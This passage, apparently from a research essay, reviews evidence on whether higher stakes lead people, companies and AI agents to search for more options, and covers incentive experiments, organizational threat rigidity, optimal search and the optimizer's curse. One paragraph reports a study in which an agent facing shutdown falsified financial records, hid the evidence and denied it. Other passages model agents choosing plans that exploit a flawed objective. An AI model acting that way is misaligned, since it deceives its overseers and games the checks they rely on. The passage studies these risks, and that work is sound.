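Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2023), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, found a similar rise in response times but a clearer improvement in decisions. They recruited 1,714 people online, each of whom played one of two games once for money. Each player chose one of four actions, and that choice and the opponent's determined the player's chance of winning a prize. The prize was $22 for some players and $2.50 for others, and everyone who missed it got $2, so the amount at stake was either $20 or 50 cents, a fortyfold difference.

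A player can solve these games by elimination. The player first rules out any action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. The player then assumes that the opponent has done the same and rules out any action that has now become inferior. The simpler game takes two rounds of this reasoning and the harder one takes three.

The larger prize increased response times by 40% to 45% in both games. In the simpler game, it raised the share of players who chose the solution by about 20 percentage points. In the harder game, that share stayed at around 15%, but players made fewer plainly inferior choices and more often chose the action one step short of the solution. That action had the highest expected payoff against the choices people actually made.

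Players who thought for longer also did better. A doubling of response time went with an 11-point rise in the chance of choosing the best reply to what opponents actually did in the simpler game, and a rise of about 8 points in the harder one. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves stress that this link does not prove the extra time caused the better choices. But they assigned the prizes at random, so the prizes did cause the overall improvement. Among players who took equally long, those offered the larger prize also chose better replies, which suggests that it made people more careful as well as slower.

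Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their tasks. In the games, a player who thinks a little longer can rule out one more action or consider the opponent's view. But a student who does not know how to combine a base rate with a test result may spend the extra minutes repeating the same mistake. Enke and colleagues conclude that such problems depend less on effort than on "the right way of looking at the problem". Their one clear improvement also fits this explanation, since anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and see that the answer is wrong.

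The games' performance profile (see the earlier section on anytime algorithms) rises step by step, while that of the abstract questions stays flat unless the person has an insight. The games also had only four possible answers, which makes partial progress easier to detect. Easier detection can't be the whole explanation, because Enke and colleagues also measured how far each base-rate answer was from the correct one, and the larger bonus did not bring the answers closer.

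### A response in the right direction, but too weak

In economists' theories of "rational inattention", people choose how much to find out by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort of attention. Dean and Neligh tested such theories in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), using pictures of 100 red and blue balls. In one experiment, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and participants had to say which. There was no time limit, so they could be right every time if they were willing to count. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Participants made 50 choices at each reward.

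The most general form of rational inattention implies that people should be at least as accurate when the reward is larger. In the 2018 draft of the paper, Dean and Neligh report that 81% of participants showed no significant violation of the theory. This test is easy to pass, since someone who was equally accurate at every reward would pass it. But the results also strongly contradicted the idea that people have a fixed capacity for attention, which would prevent them from finding out more when the reward rose. In *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2019) varied the reward in finer steps, and again most people's performance did not fall as the reward rose.

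A popular version of the theory makes a more precise prediction by assuming that the cost of attention is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. In the task with the balls, the logarithm of the odds of being right should be proportional to the reward. Someone who is right 55% of the time for 5 points should be right 83% of the time for 40 points and 98% of the time for 95. Dean and Neligh found that accuracy typically rose more slowly than this. This result is evidence against that cost function, but the same behavior could be optimal if the cost of attention rises more steeply.

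Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, found a way to test for mistakes without assuming a cost function. They studied what people would pay for help with a task. If a reminder raises the chance of earning a bonus by 29 percentage points, each extra dollar of bonus should make the reminder worth about 29 cents more. Somebody who finds reminders annoying will pay less at every bonus, but the amount they will pay should still rise with the bonus at this rate.

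In an online experiment with 2,306 people, reminders raised the chance of completing a survey by 16 percentage points when the bonus was $11 or $12. The effect was larger when the bonus was $3 or $4, because fewer people remembered without help. Each extra dollar of bonus raised what people would pay for a reminder by only 7 cents at the lower bonuses and 2 cents at the higher ones.

In another experiment, 1,465 people judged whether a picture contained more correct or more incorrect sums. They could pay to make the task easier, either by having fewer sums or by making the majority more lopsided. Having fewer sums improved accuracy by 19 percentage points, and a more lopsided majority improved it by 26. The price people would pay should therefore have risen by about 19 and 26 cents for each extra dollar of reward, but at first it rose by 10 cents for fewer sums and not at all for a more lopsided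 majority. After a round of practice, it rose by only 3 cents for either, even though some participants had received feedback. A field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni of a coding course suggested a similar pattern, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out optimal choices.

People therefore seem to be poor judges of what help with thinking is worth to them. The theory assumes that an agent knows, at least on average, how much a computation will improve its decision. An agent that underestimates this improvement will increase its thinking too little when the stakes rise.

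### Pressure and relative savings

Very large rewards can also make people perform worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Ariely, Gneezy, Loewenstein and Mazar (2009), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, paid people in rural India for their performance in games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. The people who could earn the most did worst overall. In a second experiment, with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a bonus ten times as large made students faster at pressing keys but worse at finding numbers that added up to a given total.

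People may try harder when more is at stake and still score lower, so choking does not show that they try less. In the theory so far, the stakes change how much a computation is worth but not how well the agent carries it out. For people, they can change both. Enke and colleagues offered more than a month's income and found no significant decline on any task, so large rewards do not always lead to choking. Their questions measured reasoning errors and required no physical skill or rapid memorizing.

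People can also misjudge what is at stake. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a shopper is about to buy a jacket and a calculator. The seller mentions that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% of people said they would make the trip. When the prices were swapped, only 29% did. The total bill, the saving and the drive were the same in both versions, so a rational shopper should give the same answer to both. Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated the experiment with different goods and found a weaker version of the same pattern, which it published in 2018.

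These answers conflict with the principle that only the differences between options matter. The people who changed their minds seem to have compared the saving with the price of the item. Someone who makes a trip only to save at least 10% would go to save $2 on a $20 lamp but not to save $1,000 on a $20,000 car. Such a person may search hardest where the least money is at stake. However, the questions were hypothetical.

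### How much people look at

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, asked students in Basel to choose between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card carried a number of points. Students could draw as many cards as they liked, with no effect on their pay, before choosing a deck for a final draw that paid money. In the first study, a point was worth 0.05 Swiss francs, and students drew a median of 11 cards per problem. In the second, a point was worth ten times as much, and the median was 33.

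The extra draws gave students a more accurate picture of the decks. Some decks had a rare card, such as one worth 32 points that came up one time in ten. Students failed to see the rare card in half of the trials at the lower stakes and in a quarter at the higher ones. Averaged over the six problems, the share who chose the deck with the higher expected payoff rose from 36% to 44%. When Hau and colleagues required another group to draw 100 cards at the higher stakes, the share was 51%. These figures are only a rough guide to how well people chose, because a cautious person may reasonably prefer a smaller but safer payoff.

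The comparison between the first two studies is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would be. Different students took part in each, and only those in the second had to report which cards they had seen and how often, which may have encouraged them to draw more. There is little other evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from 55 sets of experiments in which people could stop drawing whenever they liked. The median number of draws was 20. Of the earlier studies it lists on what influences sample size, only Hau and colleagues' varied the size of the reward. In the meta-analysis itself, whether people were paid for their choices at all had no significant effect on how much they drew, though they did draw slightly more when they faced losses.

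These experiments provide evidence that higher stakes can lead people to examine the options they are given more thoroughly, but almost none that higher stakes lead people to look for more options. The number of options was fixed in each experiment. The students in Basel chose between two decks, the players in the games had four actions, and Dean and Neligh's participants had two. Even if higher stakes caused all the extra draws in Basel, the students only learned more about the same two decks, including outcomes they would otherwise have missed.

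Researchers have studied wider searches by giving people more options. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, people drew about 5 samples when they had 2 options and 34 when they had 32, so the number of samples per option fell from about 2.5 to about one. *Information Overload or Search-Amplified Risk* describes how people with many options came across more rare events, and how each event had more influence on their impression of an option because they had sampled that option so little. An option that pays well only occasionally can look excellent after a single lucky draw. People who relied on the average of what they had seen therefore made riskier choices. The experimenters set the number of options, so this result concerns the effects of a wide search, whatever the reason for it.

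## How organizations search under threat

The people in these experiments chose from a fixed list, but a company in trouble usually has to come up with its own options, such as new products, a merger, or carrying on as before with fewer staff. Management researchers have two well-known theories that seem to contradict each other. One predicts that trouble makes an organization cling to what it knows, and the other that it makes the organization search.

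### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed the first theory of how organizations search under threat. They argued that a threat to an organization's vital interests has two main effects. Its members pay attention to fewer sources of information, and control passes to a smaller group nearer the top. Both effects push the organization toward the response it has practiced most. The organization also tries to save resources, for example by cutting costs.

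Staw and colleagues reviewed existing experiments on stress in individuals, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, along with research on conformity in groups and on companies in crisis. They saw the same pattern at all three levels, but admitted that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked because these fields used "threat" and "control" in overlapping but not identical ways. The pattern could also have different causes at each level. For example, a person may overlook something out of fear, while a company may miss the same thing because its chief executive has stopped asking the sales staff.

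Staw and colleagues predicted that a threatened group closes ranks if its members believe that the threat comes from outside and that they can overcome it. If members instead blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, dissent should increase and leadership should weaken. A threat could then bring more proposals into the open.

Later research is mixed. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a task. People who felt threatened held on to their first opinions more and processed information in a more biased way than people who saw the task as a challenge. But Laycock found that individuals under threat were less likely to persist with the same choice, contrary to the theory.

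An organization can also reject unfamiliar ideas that its staff have already had. Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, collected data in a company that had laid off many people after a major product launch failed. Managers gave better performance ratings to employees who suggested small improvements and worse ratings to those who suggested radical changes, and these ratings were linked to who kept their job. Two experiments with imagined threats (410 and 565 participants) supported the result for radical ideas. A company that behaves this way loses some of its candidate ideas and some of the people most likely to think of others.

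### Poor results as a reason to search

Richard Cyert and James March set out the opposing theory in 1963, building on Simon's idea of satisficing. Managers have a target, or "aspiration level", which they usually base on the company's past results and those of its competitors. If results fall short, the company searches for a solution to that particular problem, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. It usually starts by considering changes to a few parts of its current strategy, and it stops searching once results are back on target.

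Cyert and March's rule differs from rational metareasoning, in which an agent searches when it expects the benefit to outweigh the effort. A company that follows the rule would ignore a very profitable opportunity in a good year and look for a solution in a bad year even if it was unlikely to find one.

March and Zur Shapira later added a second reference point, which *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) describes as the "survival point", the lowest performance at which managers think the organization can continue. In March and Shapira's model, managers' attention can shift between the target and the survival point. When they focus on a missed target, they take risks to reach it, but if they start to worry about survival, they avoid risks that might put the company out of business. Cyert and March's theory could therefore describe a company with disappointing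 results, while threat rigidity describes one close to bankruptcy.

Michal Jirásek (2019) found some support for this in data on German listed industrial companies from 2001 to 2015. Among companies below their target, spending on research and development peaked at a moderate shortfall. Fear for survival would explain the drop at severe shortfalls, but so would a lack of cash. Serious trouble does not always end search, however. Anand, Sharma and Kohli studied managers' search effort after their own unit's results had declined, and found that managers responded faster when the whole organization's decline was steep and sustained.

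A concern for survival can also limit what a search finds. Zeijen and colleagues simulated companies that changed their strategies step by step. A company might aim to be among the top 10% of performers, for example, but refuse any change that would put it in the bottom 15%. As its competitors improved, both thresholds rose. Some companies became trapped because they would have had to fall below the lower threshold before reaching a better strategy. If that threshold was low enough, every company could eventually find the best strategy.

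Zeijen and colleagues give the maker of the BlackBerry as an example. When the iPhone and Android phones overtook the BlackBerry, the company added a clickable screen and an app store but was reluctant to give up the physical keyboard. It searched for improvements within the type of phone it already made.

### More money for the same newspaper

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, Clark Gilbert (2005) studied how eight newspaper organizations responded to the internet. He distinguished between failing to change where an organization puts its money and failing to change how it works, which earlier research had often treated as the same kind of inertia.

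Newspaper managers who saw the internet as a serious threat to print were willing to invest in an online business, but the same sense of threat made their organizations' routines more rigid. Senior managers tightened control, allowed less experimentation and relied on existing staff and skills. The online business therefore tended to resemble a printed newspaper on a screen. Routines became more flexible where managers brought in outsiders and separated the online business from its parent, which helped its staff see the internet as an opportunity.

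The threatened newspapers increased their spending but tried fewer kinds of things, so someone who looked only at their budgets would have wrongly concluded that they were searching harder. The second step of the argument from high stakes assumes that an agent uses extra effort to come up with new candidates. The newspapers spent more because more was at stake, but they used much of the money to develop an idea they already had.

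Gilbert's study covers only eight organizations in one industry, and comparing them cannot fully separate the effect of feeling threatened from their other differences. It also supports only part of the theory of Staw and colleagues, who expected threatened organizations to conserve resources.

Drug companies seem to behave differently. Keil et al. (2023), in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, found that when these companies fell short of a primary goal, they became more likely to explore unfamiliar technology and to look outside the company for ideas. One possible reason is that drug companies, unlike newspapers in the early years of the internet, already routinely explore new technology, so they can search more widely without changing how they work.

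### A small average effect

Researchers have tested Cyert and March's theory many times, with conflicting results. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, combined 113 studies and argued that most of the conflict disappears once researchers account for the type of feedback, the type of action and the company's circumstances.

A larger meta-analysis, *Unfinished business* (2023), covers 205 studies and about 3.4 million yearly observations of companies. The further a company fell below its target, the more it responded, for instance by searching, taking risks or changing its strategy. The correlation was only −0.076 (negative because lower performance goes with more response), which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in what companies do. This is consistent with earlier meta-analyses, including the one by Kotiloglu and colleagues. Above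 the target, there was no significant relationship on average.

The same meta-analysis predicted a stronger response to poor results in studies that took incentives such as stock options and bonuses into account, because managers with these incentives have more to lose personally from a bad year. It found no significant difference. This is a weak test of whether stakes matter, because it compares studies that measured incentives with studies that did not, rather than managers with large and small bonuses.

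*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 156 studies and found average effects ranging from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the circumstances and the kind of response. An earlier version (Verver and colleagues, 2018) found stronger evidence for search than for organizational change. Companies with poor results seem more willing to look for alternatives than to adopt them.

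These correlations may understate how much poor results motivate managers to search, since a company that is losing money also has less to spend on searching. They are also based on how far a company has fallen short, not on how much it could gain from a better decision.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat rigidity and found a more basic problem, which is that researchers have often departed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. The review called for more clarity about which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. A study finding that companies cut staff after a bad year would fit the theory, but it would test the theory only if the researchers also checked whether managers used less information or took control away from others.

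### When the familiar response is the right one

Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity can help when conditions have changed only a little, because a response that worked before will probably work again, and an organization that returns to it quickly is more likely to survive. The same habit makes the threat worse when conditions have changed radically.

A hypothetical example shows how a rational company could behave like March and Shapira's managers. Suppose a failing company has a 30% chance of survival if it cuts costs in the usual way. It can instead spend its remaining money on new products, each of which costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of saving the company. With $10 million left, it can try up to ten products, for a 65% chance of survival. With $2 million left, it can try only two, for a 19% chance, so it should cut costs. It needs at least $4 million for new products to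 be the better choice.

The value of survival makes no difference here, because doubling it doubles the value of both plans. The company gives up on new ideas because it can no longer make enough attempts. Threats often reduce an organization's time and money while raising the stakes, so a rigid response does not refute the theory of metareasoning. The company also has good reason to avoid new ideas if the ideas themselves could cause a disaster, as in the earlier example where only the possible loss grew.

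But the right choice depends on whether the familiar response still works. If the market has changed so much that cutting costs has only a 10% chance of success, the company with $2 million should try the new products. Its managers need new information to discover this, and if Staw and colleagues are right, a threatened organization is less likely to seek it. Relying on a familiar response can be sensible, but it is harder to justify refusing to check whether it still works when checking takes little time or money.

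### Agents without fear

A software agent has no career to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no fear, so some causes of rigidity in organizations should not affect it. But an agent that is running out of time or money must make the same calculation as the failing company. An agent may also apply rules it learned in ordinary conditions where they no longer work.

The trap that Zeijen and colleagues describe should be less of a problem for software. A company has to live with the results of each change before making the next, whereas a program that simulates plans can consider a radically different one without first going through a period of poor results. The program can still search too narrowly if it looks only at small variations on its current plan, or if it has learned to reject anything unfamiliar.

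Language models can settle on an option too early even when nothing threatens them. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that had to delegate work to one of two partners in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, they usually committed to one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was worse. A standard bandit algorithm tried both and then mostly chose the better one.

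*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) also provides some evidence of learned caution. In the study, 100 agents based on Llama 3.3 70B chose where to look for food while a predator was about, with higher numbers representing riskier places. The agents' choices averaged 5.01 with a less dangerous predator and 3.49 with a more dangerous one, compared with 5.66 and 4.23 for people. The agents' choices were also more alike than people's, and the greater danger reduced their spread by about a third, compared with about a fifth for people. This resembles rigidity, but similar choices don't show that the agents considered fewer places. Llama 3.3 is also an old model by 2026 standards.

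Other studies threatened the agent itself. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world and told them to fetch treasure. Some abandoned the task when it endangered their survival, though this varied between models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports less cautious behavior. An agent that managed a company's financial records did its job properly under normal conditions, but under threat of shutdown it manipulated the figures and could then hide the evidence and deny what it had done. Evidently, threats can make a language model depart from its usual behavior as well as make it more cautious. But the agent did not need to search widely to find this plan, since falsifying accounts is a familiar way to hide bad results.

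## Whether extra deliberation finds new options or checks existing ones

The newspapers in Gilbert's study spent more on a plan they already had, which is different from looking for other plans. An agent generates when it comes up with a new candidate, and scrutinizes when it estimates an existing one's value more accurately. The argument from high stakes depends on generation, because an agent can't choose a flood it hasn't thought of.

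Finding options and checking them overlap in practice, because people seem to do some evaluation while options are still coming to mind. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that people deciding what to do don't list everything they could do, which would include standing on their heads or buying eight cans of tomatoes.

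### How a rational agent divides its effort

Suppose an agent's best plan so far is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, for an average of 10, and its second-best plan is worth exactly 9. A check that reveals the best plan's true worth gains 1.5 on average, because half the time the agent switches from a plan worth 6 to one worth 9. Trying to think of a new plan has a 10% chance of producing one worth 15 and otherwise produces nothing useful, so it gains 0.5 on average. If both take the same effort, the agent should check first. But if the second-best plan were worth only 6, the check could not improve the decision, and the agent should look for a new plan.

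Higher stakes multiply both gains by the same factor, so they change the agent's priorities only if the two computations use up different amounts of utility. Suppose the check uses up 1.2 units and the attempt at a new plan uses up 0.1. The net gains are then 0.3 for the check and 0.4 for the new plan, so the agent should try to find a new plan first. At ten times the stakes, the net gains are 13.8 and 4.9, so the agent should check first.

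In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) studied an agent facing several closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. The agent pays a fee for each box it opens and keeps only the best reward it finds. Weitzman proved that the agent should give each box a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would make it indifferent between taking that reward and opening the box with that reward to fall back on. It should open the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once it has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every closed box. This rule can favor long shots. Because the agent can discard a poor reward, a box with a small chance of a large reward can have a higher reservation price than a box with a better average reward.

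If a box contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c, the reservation price is

R − c/p

Weitzman's example is a research department that can develop either or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. If the department could develop only one, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet the department should start with omega, which gives an expected total of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because it can skip alpha if omega succeeds and develop it if omega fails. How bad a box's low rewards are doesn't affect its place in the order, because the agent can always reject them.

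Under this formula, higher stakes can lead the agent to investigate a less promising plan first. Suppose an ordinary plan has a 50% chance of being worth 10, a strange plan has a 10% chance of being worth 12, and investigating either subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff. Their reservation prices are 8 and 2, so the agent starts with the ordinary plan and investigates the strange one only if the ordinary one fails. If both plans could be worth ten times as much and investigating still subtracts 1, the reservation prices are 98 and 110, and the agent starts with the strange plan. Its chance of choosing the strange plan rises from 5% to 10%. When the stakes are high enough, the agent investigates plans in order of their highest possible payoff, however unlikely that payoff is.

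In Weitzman's model, all the boxes are available from the start, and his paper lists newly generated opportunities among its omissions. But an endless supply of identical boxes can represent an agent that keeps thinking of new plans. Suppose each new plan is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and thinking of one takes effort worth 0.005. The reservation price is then 0.9, and the agent considers ten plans on average before finding one that good. If plans are worth 100 times as much and the effort stays the same, the agent searches until it finds a plan in the top 1%, considering 100 on average.

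Weitzman's agent also has to open a box before taking its contents. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets the agent take a closed box, which saves the fee but risks missing bad news about what is inside. The agent's choice is then closer to that of a company that can launch a product with or without testing it, and the agent has a reason to investigate a plan it already expects to choose.

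### One flawed candidate in a hundred

An invented model illustrates how generating and checking options affect the risk of an extreme solution. One candidate plan in 100 exploits a flaw in the objective, and these exploits score higher than any ordinary plan. An agent draws a fixed number of candidates, n, at random and picks the highest-scoring one, so it picks an exploit whenever it has drawn at least one. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

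Now suppose the designers add checks against what they really want, such as asking a person to read the plan. Each check catches half of the exploits, independently of the others, and never rejects an ordinary plan. An exploit passes five such checks one time in 32, so with 100 candidates the chance of choosing one falls from 63% to about 3%. The agent can start with the highest-scoring candidate and move down the list until one passes, which takes about seven checks on average.

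This result depends heavily on the checks being independent. If a quarter of exploits pass every check and each check catches two thirds of the rest, each check still catches half of all exploits. But five checks now leave a 22% risk with 100 candidates, and adding more can't lower it much.

| Candidates | No checks | Five independent checks | Five checks with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
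| 10 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 300 | 95% | 9.0% | 53% |

Checking a candidate against the flawed objective doesn't protect against the exploit, because the exploit scores highest and repeating the calculation confirms that. A rational metareasoner also has no reason of its own to run the checks that would help, because rejecting an exploit lowers its score. The designers therefore have to build these checks into the objective or the procedure, or run them themselves.

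Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, ran into the problem of shared flaws in a system of language-model agents that designs programs to solve logic puzzles. The system judged 414 designs by 42 different objectives, and gave more weight to objectives whose rankings agreed with the others. This made it less dependent on any single flawed objective. But if most objectives share a flaw, their agreement gives all of them more weight, and the method can't distinguish a well-informed majority from "an echo chamber of redundant proxies". So the researchers had another agent review the objectives in light of the research's purpose. With this reviewer, the system's designs could solve puzzles with up to 1,280 variables, compared with 905 without it. Each figure comes from one run, though, and two runs of another version, both with the same settings, reached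 2,560 and 640.

### The optimizer's curse

A candidate can also rank highest because the agent has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.0, and with 100 it is about 2.5. An agent that generates more candidates without evaluating them more carefully will therefore overestimate its choice more.

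The problem is smaller when the options differ in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the agent picks the best option 92% of the time.

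An agent that scrutinizes each option by averaging four independent estimates of it halves the standard deviation of its errors. Options that were one standard deviation apart are then two apart, so the agent picks the best one 92% of the time instead of 73%, and its average disappointment falls from 0.54 to about 0.11.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate toward the average for plans of its kind, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent estimates a familiar plan at 10, with a standard error of 1, and a strange plan at 12, with a standard error of 4. The adjusted estimates are 9.6 for the familiar plan and 8.8 for the strange one, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. Unfamiliar plans are usually harder to evaluate, so this adjustment tends to make an agent's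 choices more ordinary.

But if the strange plan really does score highest, better evaluation makes the agent more likely to choose it. If the best of the three options above is a flood, quadrupling the evaluation raises the chance that the agent chooses it from 73% to 92%, because errors in its estimates are less likely to make another option look better. More deliberation can therefore make a choice more extreme without adding any new options.

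A flawed objective can be seen as a poor estimate of what the designers want. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will then tend to pick one that the objective overrates, for the same reason that it tends to pick one whose score it has overestimated. Measuring the score more precisely won't reduce this error, so the agent needs other evidence about what the designers want.

### How options come to mind

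People seem to generate few options, and the first are often good. In *Take The First* (2003), Johnson and Raab asked athletes what they would do in a realistic sports situation. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. In this and later work with handball players, about 60% of participants chose the first option they thought of, and those who thought of one or two options made more correct decisions than those who thought of five or six. The extra options may not have caused the worse decisions, since players who are unsure what to do may list more options.

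Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, attribute the pattern to experience. Players learn from feedback which moves tend to work, and those moves come to mind first. This should help only when some options are much better than others and people have had the chance to learn which.

Studies of chess players partly support this explanation. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 34 players, some of them grandmasters, suggested about three moves per position, and the quality fell from the first to the third. When Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 players who were mostly less expert, the first move was no longer clearly better than the later ones. Experts don't always do best by answering quickly. *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making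 Better Embodied Choices* describes an experiment in which elite handball players took longer than amateurs and made better decisions.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) used nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States to examine how options come to mind. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner, then listed every dish they had considered, including any they had rejected at once. They also rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the situation.

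Of the dishes that the 185 people in the analysis remembered considering, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% scored below it. For suitability after surgery, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below it. People mostly thought of dishes they usually liked, then used the dentist's rules to choose among them. Their memory of what they had considered may be incomplete.

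Morris and colleagues also used a simulation to show why this is sensible. The simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and remembered roughly how well each had worked. Evaluating an action for the present situation took 1 unit of time, and performing one took 25. Unless past value predicted present value perfectly, the agent did best by evaluating only 2 to 12 actions.

People in the experiments typically considered two to four options, and more when they had more time, so extra deliberation does produce new options. But if options come to mind because similar ones have worked before, a few more will probably be ordinary too, because an untried plan has no record of success to bring it to mind.

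### Two ways to use extra computing power

*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP-RC, a method that adjusts how many attempts a language model makes at a problem. As the model writes, it predicts how good the finished answer will be and how much more text it will need. The method then chooses which attempts to start, continue or abandon by maximizing the expected quality of the best answer, minus a penalty for the total amount of text and the waiting time.

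Under this rule, another attempt is worthwhile when the quality of the answers is hard to predict. A second attempt adds nothing if every answer is sure to rate 0.5, but if half rate 1 and half rate 0, it raises the expected best rating from 0.5 to 0.75. Higher stakes act like a smaller penalty, so they lead to more attempts.

Manvi and colleagues tested ZIP-RC on mathematics problems with small models. On a set of competition problems from 2024, Qwen3-1.7B got 65.8% right with ZIP-RC, which could make up to eight attempts and abandon weak ones early. With about the same amount of computation, it got 53.1% right when it made three full attempts and gave the most common answer. The extra attempts helped because the model correctly identified 82% of its wrong answers after finishing them.

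The method chooses answers by predicted quality, so it would also choose an answer that earned a high rating by exploiting a flaw in the ratings. If one attempt in 100 did this, eight independent attempts would include at least one such answer 7.7% of the time. Manvi and colleagues note that extra attempts are useless if they are too similar to earlier ones. That similarity would also limit how many new exploits the extra attempts produce.

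Verifier-guided search puts more of the extra computation into checking. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues had a second model, the verifier, rate each step of a solution while the first model was still writing it. The system dropped lines of reasoning with low ratings and continued the rest. It attempted each problem ten times, choosing its tools and search method each time, and gave the answer whose steps had the highest average rating.

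On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 43.8% to 65.4% and another's from 71.2% to 81.4%. Using the verifier only to choose among ten finished answers added less than one percentage point in the main comparison. But it isn't clear how much of the gain came from adapting the search to each problem, because several fixed procedures also reached about 81% with the second model when they ran five or ten times.

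The verifier judges whether each step follows from the last, so it can prefer a solution that is correct step by step but wrong overall. Bilal and colleagues found that it was least reliable on the hardest problems. On the 30 competition problems from 2024, one fixed search method solved two (6.7%) when it looked one step ahead, three (10%) when it looked five steps ahead and one (3.3%) when it looked ten steps ahead. These counts are so small that they are weak evidence that looking further ahead made the results worse.

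In both studies, highly rated answers were usually correct, which is what the users wanted. A verifier that shared a flaw with the objective would steer the search toward exploits. If this raised the share of exploits from 1% to 3% of candidates, a search of 100 candidates would have a 95% chance of including at least one exploit, the same as an unguided search of 300.

### When more thinking makes a choice more extreme

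The effect of extra deliberation depends on where new candidates come from and what the agent checks them against. A person with an extra hour to plan dinner will probably think of a few more familiar dishes and consider more carefully whether they suit the guests, so the dinner should be better but still ordinary. A program that draws candidates from a much wider range and judges them only by a flawed score will get closer to an extreme solution the longer it searches. If an extreme solution such as the flood is already on its list, a more accurate estimate of the score may be enough to make the program choose it.

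An agent that generates more candidates can still become safer if it also adds enough checks. In the model with one exploit in 100 candidates, each doubling of the number of candidates requires about one more independent check to keep the risk the same. If higher stakes lead an agent to draw 1,000 candidates instead of 100 but it still runs five checks, the chance that it chooses an exploit rises from 3% to 27%. With nine checks, the chance is 2%. Running four more checks takes little work compared with drawing 900 more candidates, but the agent has no reason to run them under its own objective, and its designers may struggle to find nine checks that don't miss the same exploits.

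## Whether AI models think harder when more is at stake, and what longer reasoning does

Researchers can measure how much a language model writes before it answers, usually in tokens (words or parts of words). This is easier than measuring how hard a person or a company thinks. If the argument from high stakes applies to these models, they should reason longer when more depends on the answer, and longer reasoning should bring them closer to extreme solutions.

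### What determines how long a model reasons

A model's reasoning effort depends on its training and on a setting the user chooses. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. They reward correct answers and may penalize length, so the model learns roughly how much reasoning each kind of problem needs. Users can then choose a level such as low, medium or high. Within that level, the model usually determines when to stop reasoning and answer.

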